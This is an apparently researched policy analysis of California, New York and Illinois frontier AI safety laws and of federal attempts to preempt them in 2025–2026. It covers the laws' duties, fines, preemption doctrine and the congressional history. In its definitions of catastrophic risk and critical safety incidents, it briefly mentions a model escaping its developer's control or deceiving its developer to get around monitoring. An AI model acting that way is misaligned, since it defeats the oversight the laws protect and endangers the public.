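# Federal preemption threats and the durability of US state frontier AI safety laws

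## The state laws, and what federal preemption means

Three US states have laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The federal government has no comparable law. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to preempt state law, which means displacing it with federal law, but none of these attempts had succeeded by early December 2026.

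The possibility of preemption makes it harder for developers to plan. Some protections against misuse or theft of a model are expensive at the start and pay off only over several years, so a law that might be preempted within two years may not give a developer enough reason to invest in them. Whether it does depends on how likely the laws are to be preempted, what would replace them, and how much they required in the first place.

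### What the three laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) is the pattern for the New York and Illinois laws. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

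All three laws share the same narrow definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software, deepfakes and most other things that state AI laws cover.

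The main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the protections that apply past those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run).

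| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, with a duty to describe practices "in detail" | Same as California, but only from January 1, 2028 |
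| Reports on new models | At or before release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | Yes, for the same group |
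| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except the framework and audits |

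As the table shows, only California's law, SB 53, is in effect in December 2026, and it will be the only one until January. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers when it took effect. Evidence on how well the laws work will be slow to arrive. California's first anonymized summary of incident reports is due from January 1, 2027, New York's from 2028, and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

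A critical safety incident, which starts the reporting period, is any of four events: (1) unauthorized access to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury; (2) actual harm from a catastrophic risk; (3) loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or (4) a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth does not require any injury. Because the first does, stealing a frontier model's weights would not by itself trigger a report in any of the three states if nobody had yet been harmed.

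Some duties also apply to smaller frontier developers, which must publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents, and make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty sections in California and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, so those sections set no fine for smaller companies that breach these duties.

Illinois's main addition is the audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as the point where the state goes well beyond the other two. Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company, and it may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

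Levi and colleagues also place the Illinois law in a growing "patchwork" of state AI laws, which is the most common complaint from supporters of preemption. The word seems fair for state AI legislation as a whole but less so for these three laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, finds the same core template in all three, and their texts share it almost word for word. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, describes its practices in detail and pays for the Illinois audit would meet most of the three states' requirements with one program. The remaining differences are largely administrative. Illinois, for example, forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, charges it a share of the cost of administering the law, and can fine it $1,000 a day for not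 filing.

New York's law originally differed from this template. The New York State Senate's 2025 text covered models with a computing cost above $100 million and models that a developer had distilled from them, and it set the harm threshold at 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) repealed the earlier article and replaced it with California's definitions, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the final version lets a new state office make rules,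 so New York's requirements could still grow without a new statute.

### Why the laws set no minimum level of protection

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A large developer in California has to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics and then comply with its own description. The developer chooses the danger thresholds, tests and protections. If one company promised a tested filter against requests for help with biological weapons, and another promised a quarterly committee review of the issue, both documents would qualify based on the text alone, as long as each covered the ten topics and each company did what it had written.

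The developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

New York's wording is a little firmer, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, but this is still a standard only for the description. The best evidence that the amended RAISE Act contains no minimum standard for the frameworks themselves is that its sponsor, Senator Gounardes, later proposed adding one. His bill, introduced on May 15, 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the state office to adopt "minimum standards" for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

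The Illinois auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and model reports, and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit doesn't set a safety standard of its own, so a developer with a modest plan and good records should pass. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analyzed, would have introduced annual third-party audits from 2030, but they too would have tested developers against "their own safety protocols". The final text has no audits.

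SB 53 gives legal force to safety commitments that developers had been making voluntarily. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* accordingly treats the law as a set of disclosure and transparency obligations. A company that publishes a commitment to guard its model weights in a certain way, and then stops doing so without amending the framework, has broken the law. If it tells the public that it is still complying, that is probably a second violation. In California and Illinois, employees who work on these risks can report the lapse to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

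A legal duty to keep published commitments weighs most on the developers that promised most. It could even encourage vaguer promises, since a cautious lawyer will prefer a framework that is easy to comply with. The text of the laws creates that incentive, but whether promises have become vaguer is an empirical question. The duty also pushes a developer toward a particular safeguard only if the developer's own framework includes it. If the state laws disappeared, developers would no longer be legally required to keep their published commitments, but any other reasons they had for making them would remain.

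### How large the fines are

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The highest fine in any of the three laws is the $3 million that Illinois allows for a repeat violation, or 0.6 percent of the same company's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002 percent.

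Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives California's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in that maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to SB 53. The analysis also mentions that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before, which partly explains why the sponsors settled for less.

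Neither the California nor the Illinois statute has a rule for counting violations, so a developer that ignored its framework for a year might face one penalty or many, each in proportion to the violation's severity. Fifty maximum penalties in California would total $50 million, a tenth of revenue for a company at the threshold. A court would probably not impose that much unless the developer's conduct was very bad.

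The fines alone, then, could not justify an expensive safeguard. To justify a $100 million security program by the fines it avoids, a developer would have to expect it to prevent a hundred maximum California fines. Any serious effect on spending has to come from other pressures, such as the publicity of a lawsuit by a state attorney general, or customers, investors and insurers, who can read the same framework as the regulator and hold the company to it.

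### What the laws provide for if federal law intervenes

The California and Illinois laws both have severability clauses, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stays in force. A successful challenge to the duty to publish summaries of risk assessments, for instance, need not end incident reporting or whistleblower protection. The clauses make losing part of a law at least as plausible as losing all of it.

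SB 53 has two further clauses on federal law. Under the first, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Constitution would have the same effect without this clause, although the phrase "to the extent" encourages courts to strike only the preempted parts and keep the rest. Under the second, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. On that wording, a federal agency that buys AI services could override a state duty for one company by contract, without a vote in Congress, though strict conflict is a demanding test, so this route may turn out to be narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no clause on federal preemption, but it would still give way to a valid federal law.

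All three states also let a developer, under certain conditions, follow a federal rule instead of the state one. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rule then counts as complying with the state's reporting section. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York has the same arrangement, with the new office in the Department of Financial Services making the designation. In both states the substitution covers only incident reporting, so the framework duty still applies.

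In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal law counts as complying with the whole state act, a broader exemption than California's but with stricter conditions. To qualify, the federal law must also address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. In both states, a developer that chooses to comply through a federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law, so the state attorney general can still sue.

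The three legislatures were evidently prepared to accept a federal law as strict as their own. The swap clauses would not protect the state laws from a weaker federal law that expressly overrode them.

### Kinds of preemption

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a state law conflicts with a valid federal law, the state law loses its force. The two can conflict in more than one way.

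In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that federal law displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of airlines. States can preempt local rules in the same way. California's SB 53 preempts rules that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

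With implied preemption, a court infers that federal law displaces state law, although the federal statute doesn't state this. The court may find a conflict between the two. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a damages claim over a car without an airbag because a federal rule had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. A court may also find that federal law occupies a whole field, such as the radiation safety of nuclear reactors, where states may not set their own standards.

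Preemption also varies in how much room it leaves states. Floor preemption sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require more. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, forbids states to impose requirements on slaughterhouses that add to or differ from the federal ones.

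If a federal law set a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents, a floor would leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois in place, but a ceiling would override them and give every developer 15 days, which is California's current rule. Two bills could therefore set the same federal standard and have opposite effects on the states, depending on a sentence or two elsewhere in the text.

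A moratorium bars states from enacting or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, and Congress need not replace those laws with federal rules. In 1998 the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. This is only one case, but it suggests that a three-year ban on state AI laws might last longer than three years.

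A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves untouched. The federal car safety law has one that preserves ordinary damages claims in state courts. The airbag claim in *Geier* was such a claim, but it still failed. The Court held that the savings clause did not rule out implied preemption through conflict. A savings clause therefore protects state law less completely than its wording may suggest.

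### What counts as safeguard investment

Safeguard investment is spending on protections that take time to build and last for years. One example is a misuse filter, typically a second, smaller model that screens users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks those that would help someone make, say, a biological weapon. To build it, a developer needs specialists who can tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, a large set of training examples, and testers who try to get past the filter. The developer then pays to run the filter on every conversation and loses some business from legitimate scientists whose questions it blocks by mistake. The filter needs retraining for each new model, but the examples, test methods and staff carry over.

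The other example is security for model weights. A developer that wants to keep a well-resourced thief from copying its models has to restrict which employees and programs can reach the weights, limit how much data can leave the computers that hold them, and check the hardware it buys. Some of these measures affect the layout of a data center, so the company has to decide on them before construction. The measures also slow down researchers, who are used to easy access. Once they work, they protect every later model on the same machines.

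A developer can back out of the filter more easily than the secure data center. It can switch the filter off and save the running costs, though not the money it spent building it. Most of the data center's cost is sunk by the day it opens. Doubt about the law should therefore discourage investment in the data center more, at least if legal duty is an important reason for building it.

A small team can write a transparency report in time for a model's release, and little of that work has to be useful later, so the report is not a safeguard investment in this sense. Even a law with only one year left in force can get developers to write one, but it may not get them to pay in 2027 for protection that will matter most in 2030.

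The state laws affect both examples, since a framework has to cover mitigations as well as the security of unreleased weights. The incident rules add less legal pressure to spend on weight security than one might expect, because a theft that has hurt nobody does not count as a critical safety incident. Most of that pressure comes from what the developer chose to promise in its framework.

### Federal attempts, May 2025 to December 2026

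A developer that decides on a five-year security program has to look past a good deal of political noise. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy organization, had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. The main attempts since May 2025 are these:

- May 2025: the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill.
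- July 2025: the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.
- November and December 2025: House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, then gave up.
- December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.
- March 2026: the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation that called for preemption of state laws.
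- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would cover state laws on AI development.
- December 2026: no preemption statute had passed, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, judged that November's midterm elections would not end the state patchwork but could lead to a federal standard.

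## Why Congress rejected the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The 2025 moratorium failed mainly because some Republican senators feared for their own states' laws and broadband grants, and because it offered no federal rules in exchange. It passed the House and went through several versions in the Senate, where it lost 99 to 1. The vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because it came after a deal to save the ban had collapsed and nobody had asked senators to consider a federal safety standard.

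### The House ban, and what it would have done to SB 53

House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI.

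Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, moved to strike the moratorium. The committee rejected his motion 29 to 24, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. The committee vote is the better measure of support for the moratorium, because the floor vote also covered taxes, health care and much else.

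The ban had an exemption with three conditions, joined by "and", so on a literal reading a state law had to meet all of them:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permits in a way that helps AI adoption.
- It puts no substantive requirement on AI, including requirements for design, performance or documentation, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a general law applies it equally to comparable non-AI systems.
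- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

Supporters read this more generously. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favored the pause, argued in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, could still apply to AI. That may be right, since a general fraud law arguably doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exemption. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 on either reading, because SB 53 applies only to AI and isn't meant to speed up its adoption. Zweifel-Keegan came to the same conclusion in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* about state rules on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that SB 53 covers.

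California could still have enacted SB 53 in September 2025, since the House text banned only enforcement. It would then have had a law that it could not enforce until the middle of 2035:

| Duty in SB 53 | Enforceable under the House text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | A documentation requirement that applies only to AI |
| Publish a report on each new model | No | Same |
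| Report critical safety incidents | No | Another substantive requirement that applies only to AI |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Not under SB 53 | General consumer protection law might still reach a false statement |
| Protect whistleblowers | Unclear | The duty concerns employment, but only at frontier developers |

California might have argued that SB 53 regulates companies rather than models. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because the moratorium's phrase "otherwise regulating" is broad and the framework SB 53 requires describes how a company handles its models.

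A second exemption covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. SB 53 has only civil fines, so the exemption would not have covered it, but a state could in principle have escaped the moratorium by making late filing a crime. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) noted that the text left unclear whether a state could, once the ten years ended, punish violations committed during the moratorium. If it could, a cautious developer would still have had some reason to comply.

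### Why the Senate turned the ban into a condition on broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill so they could use a procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd rule lets any senator challenge a provision in a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on the budget, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to its main purpose. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

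A ban on enforcing state AI laws appears to clearly violate the Senate's Byrd rule, which restricts non-budgetary provisions in reconciliation bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later worked on the 2026 draft bill, defended the ban in committee as a necessary condition of the $500 million for federal computer systems. The argument was strained, because California's incident reports would not have prevented the Commerce Department from buying software.

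Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium more closely to the budget. Roll Call (2025) reported that his June 5 text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion federal fund for internet access, and made eligibility depend on pausing state and local AI regulation. After revisions, the committee called the measure a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted it.

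The House text would have overridden state laws without the states' consent. The Senate version would have let a state turn down the federal money and keep enforcing its laws, so SB 53 would have survived if California had been willing to give up the funding.

Senators disagreed about how much federal funding states would risk by regulating AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Cruz first put the whole $42 billion at risk and then limited the condition to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the revised text still covered the full fund. Split evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million per state, which California could easily have refused, but its share of the full fund was nearly $1.9 billion.

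### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most important Republican opponent. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also exempted common law and laws on unfair practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

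The exemptions protected a law only if it addressed AI without "undue or disproportionate burden". In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since nearly all its burden falls on AI companies. They also expected private companies to be able to sue to block enforcement. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the exemptions as real concessions to Blackburn. Arnold and Bullock's view seems stronger, because the qualifying phrase came after the whole list and a company suing to block a law would have argued that it applied to every item.

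Blackburn withdrew from the deal after about a day and, with Cantwell and others, offered an amendment to remove the provision. The operative text in the U.S. Senate draft was "Strike section 40012." The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, during a 27-hour voting session. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run for reelection, voted against it.

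Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that Cruz also voted for the amendment, but he plainly had not changed his mind about state AI laws. He blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse and conceded that many colleagues would rather not vote on the matter.

The vote count is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted the provision gone, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine helped offer the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had voiced concern since May, so the outcome probably depended on a few votes. Once supporters had lost those votes, a Republican who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The party also wanted to finish the budget bill by July 4, and the bill passed the Senate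 only because Vice President Vance broke a tie.

Blackburn's reasons for opposing the moratorium matter more than the 99-1 vote count. In a statement reproduced in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed federally preemptive legislation, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. She objected to blocking state laws before federal protections were in place, so a bill that included such protections might satisfy her. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell also hoped for a new federal framework, but she did not say that it should displace state law.

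The vote is therefore good evidence that a moratorium without federal rules is unlikely to pass. It failed when it needed only a simple majority, and outside reconciliation it would need 60 votes in the Senate. The vote is weak evidence about a bill that offers federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which opens with a title on frontier AI.

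### The case for preempting state AI laws

Supporters of the moratorium complained most often about the cost of following different rules in different states. Obernolte raised this complaint in the House committee, and Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, added that large companies could manage differing state laws but small, innovative ones could not. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a set of endorsements that Cruz's side published, the American Innovators Network called compliance "a complete barrier to entry" for startups.

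MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) gives the moratorium's opponents a fairly good reply. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 136 AI-related laws that states enacted that year, of which only 26 placed a mandate on private companies that build or use AI. Most of those 26 were narrow, covering areas such as health care and companion chatbots. Supporters can answer that companies have to plan for bills as well as laws, and state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. But the complaint about startups hardly applies to SB 53, since most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers.

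President Trump based his case for a single federal standard on competition with China, writing in November 2025 that without one China "will easily catch us in the AI race". Cantwell countered that a federal framework, which the moratorium lacked, could itself speed up American leadership. Neither estimated how much state rules slow developers down. The worry would be serious for a law that delayed releases or restricted what a model may do. SB 53 does neither, so it is unlikely to cause a large company to lose its lead over a Chinese rival.

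Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio argued from interstate commerce that the federal government should set the rules, telling Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders." This argument is harder to answer because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California imposes a strict duty, the developer may well apply it nationwide, even though voters in Ohio have no say in it. MultiState reported the same grievance among Republicans, who objected that California and Colorado could set a de facto national standard.

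Opponents reply that states are acting because Congress has not. Moreno's point is a good reason to have one federal rule, but the moratorium would have blocked the state rules without creating a federal one.

### The case against

Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, pressed that objection on the Senate floor. *AI Civil Rights Act* (Merkley, 2025) criticizes the House for proposing a "blanket" ten-year ban without any plan to deal with the technology's risks. Supporters described the pause as a way to gain time. Obernolte hoped it would not have to last the full ten years, and Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, generally supported it as a chance for Congress to write a national solution.

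The main question is whether Congress would have used the time to pass a federal law. A developer that dislikes regulation has a reason to accept a moderate federal law if the alternative is a growing number of state laws. During a moratorium, the alternative is no AI-specific law at all, so that developer could wait. The 1998 pause on internet access taxes, which Congress later made permanent, supports Merkley's side, although it is easier to go without taxes than without safety rules.

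Objections based on state authority came from both parties. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, called the moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech". Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators who opposed it thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular broadband grants.

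Some critics went further and argued that the ban would violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. That claim looks weaker because of how the Supreme Court treated preemption in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The Court confirmed that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, but it also accepted preemption clauses worded as bans on state enforcement if their effect is to give private companies a right to be free of state rules. A court could have read the House text that way.

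Concern about child safety probably did the most to weaken support for the moratorium in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of more than 130 organizations, which warned that the compromise would make states prove that their child safety laws imposed no undue burden. Cruz's side insisted that the compromise would not affect child safety laws that treated all technologies alike. That reassurance did not cover laws written specifically for AI chatbots, which several states were considering.

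Data centers later became another liability. The House text defined an AI system to include hardware and utilities. In 2026, Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, argued that the moratorium would therefore have blocked local limits on data centers, though a court might have disagreed because the text doesn't mention them. Still, several Republicans who had voted for the bill were by then campaigning on local control, which the group acknowledged the Trump administration's later proposals claimed to exempt.

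Musicians, parents and people who live near data centers gave the opposition much of its strength. A better-drafted bill could exempt state laws that address all their concerns and still preempt frontier safety laws such as SB 53. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise already left catastrophic risk out of its list of exemptions.

### The defense bill attempt of November and December 2025

House leaders tried something close to this in the autumn. On November 17 Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said that they wanted to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so supporters of unpopular provisions often try to attach them to it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Scalise and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, were leading the effort and had emerging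 rules in New York and California in mind. MultiState expected the language to be narrower than in the summer and aimed at laws like SB 53, to help win over some Republican states.

Trump endorsed the plan the next day. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "a poison pill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill could be filibustered, so it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The bill's supporters had little reason to risk it over a subject with no clear connection to defense.

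On December 2 Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking at other places. Democrats had fiercely opposed the idea, and so had several Republican lawmakers and governors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Trump turned to an executive order later that month.

This defeat bears more directly on SB 53's survival than the 99–1 vote does, because the frontier laws were now an intended target. It is also harder to interpret, because supporters dropped the plan before any vote and there was still no bill text when MultiState wrote about it in November. The defense bill remains a possible route for preemption. Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that bill, and the version that Congress enacted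 in December 2025 had a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

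## How to read the preemption clauses in the 2026 federal bills

Most of the 2026 proposals would replace state safety duties with federal ones, which the 2025 moratorium did not do. They differ widely in how much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 they would leave in force. The White House's March framework would override all three without setting any federal rules on catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would suspend the three laws' main duties for three years. Preemption under its successor, the FRONTIER Act, has no end date, but laws already in force might be spared, depending on how one undefined word is read. Revisions that Representative Lori Trahan proposed on November 19 would let stricter state laws stand.

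None of these is likely to pass before January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. After that, a preemption law will need the support of Democratic leaders and, almost certainly, the signature of a president who wants much broader preemption than they do.

### Six questions to ask of a clause

Sponsors tend to call their preemption clauses narrow, and opponents call the same clauses sweeping. Six questions help to settle who is right:

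1. What words trigger preemption? Courts read "relating to" very broadly, while "expressly regulates" reaches only laws that name the subject.
2. What subject does the clause cover? A clause on "AI systems" takes in hiring software and chatbots, but one on catastrophic-risk audits does not.
3. Do existing laws fall, or only new ones? A ban on "enforcing" state law normally reaches laws already on the books.
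4. What does the savings clause protect, and on what conditions? The "undue burden" test in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise could have cancelled most of its exemptions.
5. How long does preemption last, and do the federal duties end on the same day?
6. What federal duties replace the state ones, which companies do they cover, and when do they start?

The sixth question matters most to a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. A strict federal duty could give the developer more reason to invest than SB 53 does.

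| | White House framework, March 20 | Great American AI Act draft, June 4 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Laws that "impose undue burdens"; states may not "regulate AI development" | Laws "specifically regulating" development | Laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers |
| Subject | AI development, some uses of AI, and developers' liability for third parties | What a developer does before deployment, such as training and safety evaluation | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk |
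| Existing laws | Probably fall, since there is no exception for them | Fall | Disputed |
| Saved | General laws, zoning, and a state's own use of AI | General laws, common-law claims, and rules on activity after deployment | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and a state's own use of AI |
| Duration | No end date | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties on catastrophic risk | None for developers | Frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors, all for three years | Frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, incident reports, yearly audits, and licensed assessors for the largest developers |

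The next table applies the answers to the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its effect depends on what "new" means. The table also includes the SAFE AI Act, which was still an outline.

| Proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Great American AI Act | Framework and model reports suspended for three years; some incident reporting and whistleblower protection may survive | Framework and model reports suspended; some incident reporting may survive | Same as SB 53, with audits suspended too |
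| FRONTIER Act, if it reaches existing laws | Main duties fall; whistleblower protection survives | Main duties fall | Main duties fall; whistleblower protection survives |
| FRONTIER Act, if it reaches only later laws | Stays | Stays, but New York could not add reporting duties | Stays, with some doubt about audits that start in 2028 |
| Trahan's November revisions | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on the bill's wording | Depends on the bill's wording | Depends on the bill's wording |

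### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of recommendations with no legal force. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks prepared it, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also makes an unqualified recommendation that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

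The first test, "undue burden," is vague. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* traces the phrase to cases in which courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The framework leaves out the benefits, so a judge would ask how much a law burdens AI development or use, with no instruction to consider what the state gains. SB 53 might still pass, because its paperwork is a small burden for a large developer. It would have more trouble with the flat rule, because its framework duty concerns how a company tests and secures models during development.

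The exemption for general laws wouldn't protect the three state laws, because they all apply only to AI developers. Just Security counts frontier safety laws among the framework's main targets.

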